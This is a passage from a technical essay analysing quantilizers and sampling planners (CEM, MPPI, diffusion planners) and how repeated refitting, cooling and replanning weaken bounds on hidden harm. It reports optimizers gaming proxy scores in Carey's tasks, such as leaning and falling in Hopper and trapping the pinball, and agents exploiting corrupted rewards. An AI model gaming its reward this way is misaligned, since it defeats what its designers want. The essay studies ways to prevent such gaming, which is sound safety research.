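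Whether this planner is more or less dangerous than a quantilizer depends on which plans are harmful. Suppose the harmful plans are those between 2.9 and 3.1, which make up about one in 1,100 base draws. A 0.1-quantilizer picks a harmful plan less than 1 per cent of the time, while nearly all of the planner's draws are harmful after five rounds of refitting. But if the harmful plans are those above 4, the quantilizer picks one about once in 3,200 draws, while the planner's Gaussian produces one about once in 40 million draws after a single refit, and even less often after further rounds.

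The stopping point depends on the elite fraction q. The mean stops at 2.01 when half the plans are elites and at 3.87 when 1 per cent are. One base draw in 45 exceeds the first value, and one in 18,000 exceeds the second. Blending the old parameters with the new ones, a common refinement, does not change the stopping point. If the planner keeps a share α of the old mean and standard deviation, the step in the mean and the reduction in spread both shrink by the factor 1 − α. These factors cancel when the steps are summed, so the mean still ends at 2.98 for q = 0.1 but takes longer to get there.

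### Plans with many steps

Early collapse is much weaker for long plans. Pinneri and colleagues, whose plans have 30 steps, note that CEM planners usually sample each action independently, so they fit a separate variance for each number in the plan but no correlations.

Suppose a plan consists of 30 independent numbers, each standard normal under the base distribution, and the score is their sum divided by √30, which is also standard normal. Selecting the top tenth of plans, the elites, reduces the variance of the score by 0.831. This reduction is spread over 30 numbers, so the variance of each falls by only 0.831/30, to 0.972. The elites' numbers are also negatively correlated, since a high value in one place allows a lower value elsewhere. A planner that fits only separate variances ignores these correlations, so the scores it draws in the next round have a standard deviation of 0.986,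 compared with 0.411 among the elites.

The mean score therefore keeps rising by almost the full 1.755 each round. It reaches 5.19 after three rounds and 8.53 after five. About one base draw in ten million exceeds 5.19. The mean would stop rising only at about 126, but real steering angles and throttle commands have limits, so a planner would normally reach the best available score long before that. The maximum density ratio is about 10²⁴ after one round, although it occurs in a region that even the refitted Gaussian almost never samples.

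For long plans with separate variances, the description of a maximizer with a slow start is fairly accurate. When scores are noisy, however, *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* shows that repeated refits favour a high quantile of a plan's scores over a high average. Small batches also make the result less predictable. Moss warns that CEM can settle on a local optimum when it has too few samples or starts with too narrow a spread.

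### Refitting only the mean

A planner can avoid the collapse by not updating the covariance, as Williams and colleagues did in the CEM controller for their car. They also tried several simple ways of letting the covariance grow again after it had shrunk, but none worked well enough in general.

With a fixed covariance, the maximum density ratio is infinite after one round. In the one-dimensional example, a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation 1 has a density ratio of exp(m × x − m²/2), which has no upper bound as x increases. After one round, the chance of drawing a plan above 4 is 1.2 per cent, about 390 times the base probability. The mean rises by 1.755 every round without limit, and passes 5 in the third.

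MPPI in its usual form also moves only the mean, but its weights can correct for sampling around the nominal plan instead of the base distribution. The correction multiplies each weight by a likelihood ratio, the plan's density under the base distribution divided by its density under the sampling distribution. If the base distribution is centred at α times the current nominal plan, with α between 0 and 1, whether the effects of repeated rounds compound depends on α.

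For example, if the score is again x, the standard deviation is 1 and the temperature λ is 0.5, weighting the Gaussian by exp(x/λ) moves its mean by 1/λ = 2. If the nominal plan is u, the base is centred at α × u, so the new nominal plan is α × u + 2.

- With α = 0, every round gives 2. The planner re-estimates the same selected distribution each time, so extra rounds do no harm.
- With α = 1, the nominal plan moves to 2, 4, 6 and so on, as if the temperature were falling.
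- With α = 0.9, it settles at 20, as if the temperature were 0.05 and the base fixed.

A fixed base also preserves the earlier guarantee that, for bounded scores, the selected distribution's cost factor is at most exp(R/λ), no matter how many rounds are run. But MPPI executes an average of that distribution, so the guarantee applies to the executed plan only if hidden costs are convex.

### Cooling MPPI towards the optimum

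Some recent versions of MPPI become maximizers by design. Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, studied systems without random disturbances, where the planner adds noise only to explore. Each round, their algorithm multiplies the sampling standard deviation by a fixed factor below 1 and the temperature by the square of that factor. They proved that, for smooth problems without constraints, the ideal MPPI solution then converges to the exact optimum. When the standard deviation is β times its initial value, the error in the controls is of order β² and the excess cost is of order β⁴.

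According to *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), lowering the temperature removes the error by bringing MPPI to the optimizer, but shrinking the covariance alone generally leaves it at its nominal plan. Shrinking the covariance also doesn't restore the cost bound, because a distribution that shrinks to a point has an unbounded density ratio wherever the point lies.

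Homburger and colleagues' algorithm does include the likelihood-ratio correction. However, the base distribution in the correction shrinks along with the samples, so it is no longer the one the designer started with. A short derivation shows what remains of the original. With initial temperature λ₀ and initial base p, a Gaussian centred on zero control, the selected distribution at scale β is proportional to

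exp( [score(u) + λ₀ × ln p(u)] / (β² × λ₀) ).

As β approaches zero, the planner picks the plan with the highest value of score + λ₀ × ln p, so the base distribution only penalizes unusual plans. Carey pointed out that maximizing this kind of weighted sum of score and resemblance can do unlimited harm. With the score x and λ₀ = 0.5, the mean stays at 2 as β falls, a value that one base draw in 44 exceeds. Yet the maximum density ratio is 29 at β = 0.5, 75 at β = 0.1 and 739 at β = 0.01. The ratio grows because the planner's choices become less random, even though they don't become more extreme.

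Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the planner set its own cooling rate in *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback*. The planner measures how evenly the weights are spread over the samples, cools quickly while they are even, and slows down once a few samples dominate. In one test, where a simulated point mass had to get past three obstacles with 3,000 samples per round, the median number of rounds fell from 48 with a fixed cooling rate to 13 with the adaptive one.

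Their measurements also show how quickly protection can disappear. They track the effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, which ranges from 1 when a single sample has all the weight to the number of samples when all weights are equal. In the three-obstacle test, it fell within four rounds from 91 per cent of the samples to below 0.1 per cent, or fewer than three samples. The sum of the squared weights was therefore above 1/3, and the largest weight is at least as large as that sum. By the counting argument, the limit for executing one plan drawn with these weights is N times the largest weight, or more than 1,000. That factor is relative to that round's Gaussian, which had already moved away from the base.

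Wang, Sun and colleagues added a safeguard against such collapses to keep the estimate accurate. It slows the cooling but never stops it, so it does not limit hidden costs.

Cooling does not always produce a good maximizer either. In a harder test with a narrow corridor, the full method succeeded in 22 of 100 runs and the fixed cooling rate in 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The convergence proof relies on Homburger and colleagues' conditions, including smoothness, but these tests used nonsmooth costs. Lei and colleagues show that, even with nonsmooth costs, ideal MPPI approaches the optimum as the temperature falls, provided the optimum is unique and the base distribution gives plans near it enough probability. But this result assumes unlimited samples, and their bound on the sampling error grows as the temperature falls.

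### Why small steps do not add up to a small distance

A designer might try to control refitting by limiting how far each new distribution moves from the previous one. Setting α = 1 in MPPI has this effect. Williams and colleagues describe it as a penalty on deviating from the previous plan and find it useful for smooth motion.

Such a limit restricts how far the distribution can drift in each round, but not in total. Shifting a standard normal by d standard deviations gives a KL divergence of d²/2 from the original. Suppose the limit is 0.005 per round, which allows a shift of 0.1. After 30 rounds the mean can be at 3, where the KL divergence from the base is 4.5. This is 30 times the sum of the per-round divergences, 0.15, because divergence grows with the square of the distance. After 100 rounds the divergence from the base can be 50.

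Limits on the density ratio behave more predictably, since ratios multiply. If each round makes no plan more than 1.1 times as likely as before, T rounds make no plan more than 1.1^T times as likely, which is about 117 times for 50 rounds. This is a guarantee if the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance, but not if the planner keeps going until its score stops improving. An ordinary Gaussian refit doesn't keep within a per-round limit, as the jump from 10 to 15.5 in the first round shows.

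### Mixing in base samples and capping the total ratio

Another option is to mix some samples from the base distribution back in, as Williams and colleagues do with their few samples around zero control. Mixing keeps every base plan possible, but the cost bound requires a limit on how much more likely any plan can become than under the base distribution. If a distribution has a maximum density ratio of 686, replacing half of it with the base still leaves a ratio of about 343. Reducing the ratio to 10 would take 98.7 per cent base samples. With a fixed covariance the ratio is infinite, and only sampling entirely from the base distribution makes it finite.

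Capping the density ratio to the original base does give a bound. Let p be the base density and g the density of the refitted Gaussian. The planner draws a plan a from g and executes it with probability min(1, c × p(a)/g(a)). Otherwise, it executes a fresh draw from the base. Accepted draws contribute at most c × p(a) to the probability density of executing plan a, and the fallback contributes at most p(a). The cost factor is therefore at most c + 1, however many times the planner has refitted.

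The cap lowers the expected score. With c = 9 in the one-dimensional example, the planner accepts 82 per cent of its draws after one refit and has an expected score of 1.39. After three refits, it accepts fewer than 4 per cent and the score drops to about 0.1. The 0.1-quantilizer, which has the same limit of 10, scores 1.755. A single gentler refit, with an elite fraction of 15 per cent and no cap, does better than the capped planner. It gives a Gaussian with a mean of 1.55 and a maximum density ratio of about 10.

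### Correcting back to the original base

The most promising repair comes from rare-event simulation, where CEM originated. Moss explains that the fitted distribution g is used there only to propose samples, and each sample is then weighted by its likelihood ratio, p(a)/g(a). A plan that g produces a hundred times as often as p does therefore counts for a hundredth as much. Chaudhuri, Wolpert and Tracey use weights of this kind within CEM, but their purpose is to reuse earlier samples for tuning the balance between exploring and narrowing the search.

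A planner could use the same weights to recover a quantilizer:

1. Run CEM as usual to obtain a proposal distribution g.
2. Draw M new plans from g and give each the weight p(a)/g(a).
3. Go down the ranking from the top until the weights add up to q × M, counting only part of the last plan's weight if necessary.
4. Execute one of these plans, each with a probability equal to its counted weight divided by q × M. If the whole batch has too little weight, use the leftover probability for a fresh draw from the base distribution.

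The bound follows from adding up the weights of the draws instead of counting them. Let S be any set of plans. One draw contributes an average weight to S of g(a) × p(a)/g(a) summed over the plans in S, which is p(S). A batch therefore has an expected total weight in S of at most M × p(S). Dividing by q × M shows that the chance of executing a plan in S is at most p(S)/q, plus at most p(S) from the fallback. The cost factor is therefore at most 1/q + 1 for any proposal distribution, provided the planner fixes g, M and q before drawing the final batch.

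With a good proposal, this saves many samples. Suppose q = 0.001 in the one-dimensional example, so the cut-off is 3.09, and the proposal is a Gaussian centred on the cut-off with the original standard deviation of 1. A thousand draws then estimate the base probability above the cut-off to within about 6 per cent. Drawing from the base distribution would take nearly 300 times as many samples for the same accuracy. The fixed covariance that made the maximum density ratio infinite is an advantage here, because the planner no longer executes uncorrected draws from the Gaussian.

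This repair fails when the Gaussian has collapsed. After three refits, a thousand draws fall almost entirely between 2.55 and 3.0, a range with a base probability of 0.4 per cent. For q = 0.1 the planner needs a total weight of 100, but a typical batch provides about 4. The average over all possible batches is still correct because draws far from the mean have enormous weights, but they are so rare that the planner will never sample one. It therefore falls back on the base distribution about 96 per cent of the time, which keeps it safe but gains almost nothing.

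Rescaling the weights to sum to 1, as MPPI does, is dangerous because the planner then never falls back. It always picks from the range 2.55 to 3.0, and its cost factor is about 250 instead of 10.

The likelihood ratios have finite variance only if the proposal's variance is more than half of the base's, and a single refit with an elite fraction of 0.1 reduces the proposal's variance to 17 per cent of the base's. Adding base samples to the final batch helps, because if a fifth of the proposal distribution is the base, no weight can exceed 5. Of a thousand draws, about 200 then come from the base, and about 20 of those land in the top tenth. With a weight of about 5 each, they supply roughly the total weight of 100 that the planner needs. The other 800 draws, from the refitted Gaussian, add only about 4, so the planner does little better than one round of elite selection with 200 samples.

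## Whether the guarantee survives replanning

Even a perfect quantilizer can lose its guarantee if it chooses again at every step. The cost factor of 1/q applies to one choice in one state, but earlier choices help determine that state. The controller on Williams and colleagues' car replans 40 times a second, so it makes 50 choices in 1.25 seconds.

### How the factor compounds

At every step, the base agent draws a fresh plan from the base distribution and executes only its first action. The quantilizing agent does the same but draws from the top fraction q of those plans. The quantilizing agent's density for a first action, divided by the base agent's, is an average of the same ratio over all the plans that begin with that action. Each plan's ratio is at most 1/q, so the first action's ratio cannot exceed 1/q either.

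The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the state changes that follow them. The state changes have the same probabilities for both agents and cancel, which leaves

density ratio of a trajectory = Π Q(aₜ | sₜ) / p(aₜ | sₜ) ≤ (1/q)^T for T steps.

With q = 0.1 and 50 steps, the limit is 10⁵⁰. Reducing it to 10 requires q = 10^(−1/50), or about 0.955. The agent then discards only the worst 4.5 per cent of plans at each step and does little more than imitate the base distribution. If the agent instead executes a single plan drawn with MPPI's weights at each step, the factor per step is exp(R/λ), where R is the range of the scores and λ is the temperature. Keeping the total factor to 10 over 50 steps requires a temperature of about 22R, which gives all plans nearly equal weights.

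The limit can matter even when it is far below 10⁵⁰. Suppose the delivery robot can reach a narrow alley by taking three consecutive turns. The base agent takes each turn one time in ten, so it enters the alley on one trip in a thousand. Every trip through the alley does $2,000 of damage to parked cars, so the base agent's expected hidden cost is $2 per trip. If the alley is a shortcut, plans that take the next turn make up the top tenth at each junction. A 0.1-quantilizer that replans at each junction therefore takes all three turns on every trip, at a cost of $2,000 per trip. If it instead chose once between whole routes, its expected cost would be at most $20 per trip.

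Long plans often weaken the effect, because the first action contributes only a little to the score. In the earlier example with 30 independent numbers per plan, selecting the top tenth raises the average of each number by 1.755/√30, or 0.32 standard deviations. After 50 steps, the sum of the executed actions is typically 2.3 standard deviations above the base average, and about one base trajectory in 85 exceeds that level. If each score depended on the first action alone, the sum would typically be 12.4 standard deviations above average. But a designer can't rely on long plans to weaken the effect, since at a junction the first action may decide the whole score.

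### When hidden costs add up step by step

The factor does not compound if hidden costs add up over the steps and the base agent is safe from every state that the quantilizer reaches. Let c be a limit on the base agent's expected hidden cost at the next step, from any such state. By the cost bound, the quantilizer's expected cost at that step is at most c/q, whatever happened before. Adding up the steps gives

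expected total hidden cost ≤ T × c/q.

For 50 steps and q = 0.1, the total is at most 50 × 10 × c, or 500c. If c is 4 cents, the limit per trip is $2 for the base agent and $20 for the quantilizer.

A record of the base agent's average cost does not establish this condition. The robot in the alley example averages $2 of damage per trip under the base distribution only because it seldom enters the alley, where even ordinary driving scratches cars. A quantilizer that copied the base agent exactly inside the alley would still do $2,000 of damage, since the harm comes from reaching the alley. The designer would have to test the base agent from the states that the quantilizer prefers, which have the fewest records.

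### Taylor's repeated games

MIRI reports that Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. She also considered a more favourable case, a sequence of independent games in which both the score and the hidden cost add up across games. A choice in one game then cannot worsen the starting position in the next, so the condition on c is much easier to meet.

Replanning poses a difficulty when the designer cannot assume independent costs. For example, suppose there are 50 games and the score of each is standard normal under the base distribution. The agent can quantilize in every game, or once over complete sequences of 50 actions.

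| Procedure | Average score per game | Limit on the cost factor over all games |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 in every game | 1.755 | 10⁵⁰ |
| q = 0.955 in every game | 0.10 | 10 |
| q = 0.1 once, over whole sequences | 0.25 | 10 |

Choosing a whole sequence gains more under the same limit than making 50 cautious choices, as Taylor's optimality result requires, but the gain per game is still only a seventh of the first agent's. The total score of a sequence has a standard deviation of √50, so the top tenth of sequences averages 1.755 × √50 in total, or 1.755/√50 per game. Over 1,000 games, the gain falls to 0.06 per game. A quantilizer with a fixed q therefore behaves more like its base distribution as the sequence gets longer.

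If the hidden costs are separate and the base's expected cost is at most c in every game, the factor in the first row is also 10, and the agent can keep its full gain of 1.755.

### Limiting how often the agent visits each state

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A quantilal policy limits the density ratio of states instead of actions. The theory applies to finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions, known probabilities of moving between states, and a score for each state.

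Let b(s) be the share of time that the base policy spends in state s, and r(s) the share under a new policy. Later steps count for less in these shares if the model discounts the future. The hidden cost is an unknown penalty for being in a state. It is never negative, and its average under the base policy is at most k. A policy is quantilal if it maximizes

Σ r(s) × score(s) − k × max over s of [r(s)/b(s)].

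This expression is the policy's guaranteed value. The proof is the same as for the cost bound, with states in place of plans. The guarantee is exact because the entire penalty could fall on the state with the largest ratio.

In the alley example, a policy whose largest ratio is 10 can spend at most ten times as much time in the alley as the base policy does, whether the robot gets there by one strange action or by three common ones. Visiting a state that the base policy never visits would make the ratio infinite, so a quantilal policy never visits such a state either.

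If the agent could choose any distribution over states, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. It cannot, since a robot has to drive through some streets to reach others, and so quantilal policies have no simple description as a draw from a top fraction. They do share some properties with ordinary optimal policies:

- A quantilal policy always exists, and some quantilal policy needs only the current state and the time to choose an action.
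- If the discount is geometric, meaning that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the current state is enough.
- The guaranteed value converges as the discount disappears, provided the base policy depends only on the current state.

Unlike an optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to choose at random. It can also depend on where the task begins, because the worst possible penalty depends on how often the base policy visits each state from there.

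Computing a quantilal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the model. The original method finds the guaranteed value by linear programming, then finds the action probabilities one at a time by binary search. A direct formulation also works for geometric discounts. Let x(s, a) be the share of time spent taking action a in state s, and m the largest ratio. The program maximizes the total of x(s, a) × score(s), minus k × m, under two sets of linear constraints:

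- The time spent in each state equals the flow into it from the starting distribution and from other states.
- The time spent in state s is at most m × b(s).

In state s, the policy then takes each action with probability proportional to x(s, a).

Polynomial time can still be impractical for a robot because the model can have so many states. If ten quantities describe the robot's state and each takes 20 values, there are about 10 trillion states. The harm must also depend only on the state, so damage from heating one spot for too long counts only if the state records how long the tool has been there.

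Replanning can undo this guarantee too. If the robot recomputes a quantilal policy at every junction, using its current position as the starting point, it can depart from the base policy by the full ratio again each time. Once the robot has made two turns, the base policy has a one in ten chance of entering the alley, so a ratio of 10 allows the robot to enter it every time. To keep the guarantee, the robot has to compute the policy once and follow it to the end of the task.

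### Drawing once and staying with the choice

The quantilising agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) avoids compounding by making a single random choice of state. The paper studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, such as a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The quantilising agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks one uniformly from those whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays.

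Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose at most m of the n states are corrupt, and at most a share δ of states has a true reward below δ, for every δ. At least (1 − δ)n states then pass the threshold, and the chance of drawing a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)n). The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)n)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/n), where the agent loses at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))² per step on average compared with the best policy. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other and to stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these two requirements typically fail outside toy problems. The agent also has to visit every state before it chooses, which would make it unsuitable for controlling a car.

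The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. The corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, each goal tile was worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table compares the agent's average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps with that of two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. The softmax version chooses actions with exponential weights.

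| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent did much better than the others, except with one goal tile and δ = 0.8. The formula gives δ = 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25, but its assumption about high rewards fails on this grid, where most tiles are worth only 0.1. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because where the agent ends up depends on a single draw.

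The safety of a random draw depends on what the agent draws over. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Softmax spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there, whereas an agent that draws between the two states picks each half the time. The exponential weights are only part of the problem. An ordinary quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over a hundred such actions would also fail, because 99 per cent of its base choices are already harmful.

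Drawing uniformly among high-reward policies can fail for a similar reason, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of the agent therefore finds separate groups of states, each supplying enough reward to support some policy. It draws one state from all the groups combined and follows the policy for that state's group, so policies that collect reward from more states are proportionally more likely to be chosen. Everitt and colleagues proved a bound for this version that doesn't require the agent to stay in one state, but the bound is often weak, and they consider the procedure unsuitable for practical use.

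### What carrying over the last plan does

Most sampling planners sample around the previous plan at each step instead of returning to a fixed base, which moves the base towards high scores. Even a planner that updates its plan once per step refits each action many times, because the action stays in the plan for many steps before the machine executes it. On Williams and colleagues' car, a 2.5-second plan contains 100 control steps, so the planner updates each action 100 times.

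Suppose a CEM planner uses the earlier plans with 30 independent numbers, runs one round per step, resets the covariance each time and carries over the mean. Each round moves each number by 0.32 standard deviations, so an action that reaches the front of the plan after 30 rounds has moved by 9.6 standard deviations. It would have moved by 0.32 if the planner had restarted from the fixed base.

Carrying over the plan in MPPI acts like running extra rounds. In the earlier example, one update moves an action by 2. Over 100 updates, the action can move by 200 if the base is centred on the nominal plan, but it stays at 2 if the base is fixed at zero. Real scores and actuators have limits, so no steering command would reach 200, but without a fixed base, nothing in the method stops the plan from moving all the way to the best available score.

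A quantilizer that samples around its last plan still limits expected harm to 1/q times that of its current sampling distribution. This limit gives little assurance, because earlier optimization shaped that distribution and nobody has shown it to be safe. Using likelihood ratios to correct back to the original base distribution restores the limit for each step, but the limits still multiply over time.

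### Restarting at each step or choosing a policy once

Restarting from the fixed base at each replanning step is enough to keep the guarantee if hidden costs sum across steps and the base agent acts safely when started from any state the planner reaches. If the designer can't show that both conditions hold, quantilizing once over whole policies gives a guarantee for the entire task. Carey describes multi-step tasks this way, treating each policy as a single action and scoring it over a complete episode.

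A sampling planner could draw N policies from a trusted distribution, simulate each from start to finish, keep the best k, and run one of them at random without selecting again. By the counting argument, the expected hidden cost of the whole task is at most N/k times that of a policy drawn directly from the trusted distribution. The robot can still react to surprises because a policy's actions, unlike a fixed sequence of commands, depend on what the robot observes. However, the gain per step is small in long tasks, as the 50 games illustrate.

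To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked recorded episodes by total score and trained a network to imitate only the best ones, step by step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, training on the top 1 per cent of 3,835 episodes worked substantially better than training on all of them. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

Imitating the best episodes step by step can also lose the guarantee. Suppose half of those episodes include a risky action early on, the other half include a different one later, and none includes both. A network whose only input is the current state may learn to take each risk half the time, so that it takes both in a quarter of its runs. If taking both causes a disaster, the network will cause disasters that never occurred in the demonstrations.

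The planner can also track the density ratio as it acts. It restarts from the fixed base at each step and multiplies together the ratios of the actions it has executed. It quantilizes only while this product is at most q × B, and otherwise acts as the base agent would. Each quantilized choice multiplies the product by at most 1/q, so the density ratio of the whole trajectory never exceeds B, however long the task lasts. In the alley example with q = 0.1 and B = 100, the robot quantilizes at the first two junctions and leaves the third turn to the base agent. It enters the alley on one trip in ten, for an expected cost of $200, which is 100 times the base's $2. This method requires the density ratio of each first action, which can be estimated only roughly from a small batch.

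The designer can apply the cost bound anew whenever the task returns to a familiar state. If the delivery robot ends every trip at its depot with a full battery and no lasting effects on the street, each trip resembles one of Taylor's independent games. Quantilizing once per trip at q = 0.1 then limits the expected cost to $20 per trip, however many trips the robot makes.

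## Whether the base distribution deserves trust

The quantilizer's bound is the base distribution's expected hidden cost multiplied by 1/q, so a bad base distribution makes the guarantee worthless. If one base plan in five injures a bystander, a 0.1-quantilizer's bound on the probability of injury is 2, which is no constraint because no probability exceeds 1. For harm that either happens or doesn't, the bound is informative only if the base probability is below q.

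### Gaussian noise as a base

CEM and MPPI planners usually generate candidate plans by adding Gaussian noise to a nominal plan. Engineers choose the spread of this noise so that the search covers enough alternatives, and they don't claim that a machine would be safe if it executed plans sampled this way.

Random motor commands can be harmful. Suppose a torque command beyond some limit in either direction damages a robot arm's gearbox, and the score counts only how fast the arm reaches a cup. Each plan has 30 commands, drawn independently from a Gaussian centred on zero. If the limit is three standard deviations from zero, 8 per cent of base plans damage the gearbox, and a 0.1-quantilizer could choose a damaging plan up to 78 per cent of the time. If the designer doubles the standard deviation to search more widely, 99 per cent of base plans cause damage, and the quantilizer's bound is useless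 for any q.

A designer could test the noise distribution by executing plans drawn from it and counting the accidents. If the true accident rate is h, the chance of n runs without an accident is (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when n reaches about 3/h. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one plan in 10,000 causes an accident therefore takes about 30,000 harmless runs. A simulator makes such a test easy to run, but the test can then detect only the kinds of harm that the simulator models.

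### A prior learned from random movements

Another option is to learn the base distribution from recorded behaviour. Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) built a planner that does this for a simulated arm with two joints, in *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*. Carey describes it as an independent rediscovery of quantilization. They were worried about errors in the learned model of the arm's movements, because a planner that searches freely tends to find actions unlike any in the training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. With simpler models, some plans relied on an object moving before the arm had touched it, or on the arm passing through the object.

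To prevent this, Mishra and colleagues trained a second network on the recorded actions. It takes a code of eight numbers and the preceding actions, and produces a segment of ten actions. Codes drawn from a standard normal distribution give segments that resemble the recordings. The planner searches over codes instead of actions. In tests with 100 target positions per task, this method gave the best true performance and the smallest gap between predicted and true reward.

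The purpose is close to that of a quantilizer, with the model's errors as the hidden cost. But the planner follows the gradient of the predicted reward to a single set of codes instead of drawing at random from a top fraction, and nothing in its objective penalizes improbable codes. Only one random code in 57,000 lies more than six units from the origin, yet the planner can choose one if its predicted reward is higher. In practice the search probably didn't go far, because it usually took about 100 iterations and the optimizer moves each number by roughly 0.01 per iteration, or about 1 in total. That distance depends on the settings and does not cap the density ratio.

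The recordings were also of smooth random torques rather than of a person doing the task. Staying close to them keeps the model's predictions accurate, but it would not protect a bystander if random torques were dangerous. A planner that drew N codes at random, ranked the resulting plans and executed one of the best k would satisfy the N/k bound, but only relative to random torques.

### Ranking plans from a cloned policy

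Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict what a demonstrator would do in each state. *Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) uses a cloned policy to guide an MPPI-style planner. At each simulated step, the planner takes the cloned action, adds Gaussian noise and mixes in the previous plan. It then takes an exponentially weighted average of the simulated plans and executes the first action.

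When the recordings came from a mediocre policy, planning raised a simulated two-legged walker's score from 15.4 with plain cloning to 41.0, where 100 is roughly the level of a fully trained policy. The walker's scores varied widely between runs. Planning also raised a running robot's score from 35.0 to 44.6 but barely changed a hopping robot's. In a separate walking test, replacing the cloned policy with a Gaussian prior made the planner worse. The method was weaker when the recordings came from random or mixed behaviour, which Argenson and Dulac-Arnold say is probably because it relies on the cloned policy.

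Later planners often replace the cloned network with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible plan remains. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes such planners as sampling futures, selecting among them and replanning. In *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) drew N plans from a cloned diffusion model and executed the first action of the best one. This averaged 66.0 on six locomotion datasets, compared with 41.9 for behaviour cloning. However, the cloning results came from other papers and a simpler network, so the difference is not due to selection alone.

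Zhou and colleagues also gave the walker a new score that rewarded only a particular height. Depending on the target height, the walker lunged forward with its head down, balanced or jumped repeatedly. Every candidate plan came from a model of the recorded behaviour, but selecting again at every step produced behaviours that were not in the recordings.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison with unguided sampling in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy by cloning alone, froze it, and ranked its proposed actions with a critic, a separate network that estimates an action's long-term value. The table gives success rates on Cube-Double, a simulated manipulation task. The cost factor applies to a single choice and follows from the counting argument.

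| Action executed | Success rate | Cost factor per choice |
|---|---|---|
| One cloned action | 7.2% | 1 |
| Random one of 32 | 6.7% | 1 |
| Best of 2 | 69.3% | 2 |
| Best of 4 | 77.1% | 4 |
| Best of 8 | 69.3% | 8 |
| Best of 16 | 68.8% | 16 |
| Best of 32 | 62.4% | 32 |

Sampling more actions didn't help unless a critic ranked them. Over all 30 tasks, the same kind of critic raised the average success rate from about 14 per cent for plain cloning to 68 per cent. Choosing the better of two actions had a large effect on Cube-Double, but the planner makes that choice at every step, and a factor of 2 per step compounds to over 1,000 in ten steps.

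Lin and colleagues attribute the decline in larger batches to actions outside the recorded data, which are more likely to appear in a larger batch and which the critic tends to overrate. On a puzzle task, however, success peaked at 16 candidates and hardly fell at 32, so the best batch size depends on the task. A planner could also draw 32 actions and pick at random among the best eight. This has the same cost factor as taking the best of four, but a higher expected score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average is 8.6, compared with 8.0 for the best of four.

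*Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a softer form of this random selection. Its agent draws 50 to 200 actions from a diffusion policy and picks one at random, with weights that depend on the critic's values. This consistently gave better returns than executing a single sample. As in MPPI, the cost factor has a useful limit only if the designer caps the weights.

*Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) instead steers each plan towards higher reward while the diffusion model is still removing noise. The finished plan is no longer a draw from the base distribution, so the counting argument doesn't apply.

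### Carey's three tasks

Carey tested quantilization on three games in which the score differs from what the designer wants.

| Task | Demonstrations | Score | True objective | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean of the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
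| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The experimenter recorded the Mountain Car episodes by playing the game. For Hopper, Carey produced 1,462 episodes and a student volunteer produced 2,273, which add up to 3,735, although the stated total is 3,835. The pinball episodes came from a public dataset. For the networks that imitated only the best episodes, the description of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each value.

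The optimizers gamed the score in all three tasks and achieved a lower true reward than the quantilizers. In Hopper, the quantilizers outperformed plain imitation only at q = 0.01, and larger values of q brought no substantial improvement.

Hopper had two advantages over the other tasks, in which quantilizing did not beat imitation. People who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the highest-scoring episodes were good ones. Hopper also had the most data. One per cent of its demonstrations is 38 episodes, compared with nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball, which are very few for training a network.

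Video Pinball is the only task that meets the cost bound's assumption of no hidden benefits, but lowering q did not clearly raise the score there. The networks apparently failed to reproduce the selection, so the result is weak evidence about quantilizers. In Hopper, the agent executed the average of the movements its network predicted for each joint, whereas a quantilizer would have drawn one at random. The experiments support imitating the best demonstrations when there are enough of them, but they do not test the cost bound directly.

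### Errors in a learned imitator

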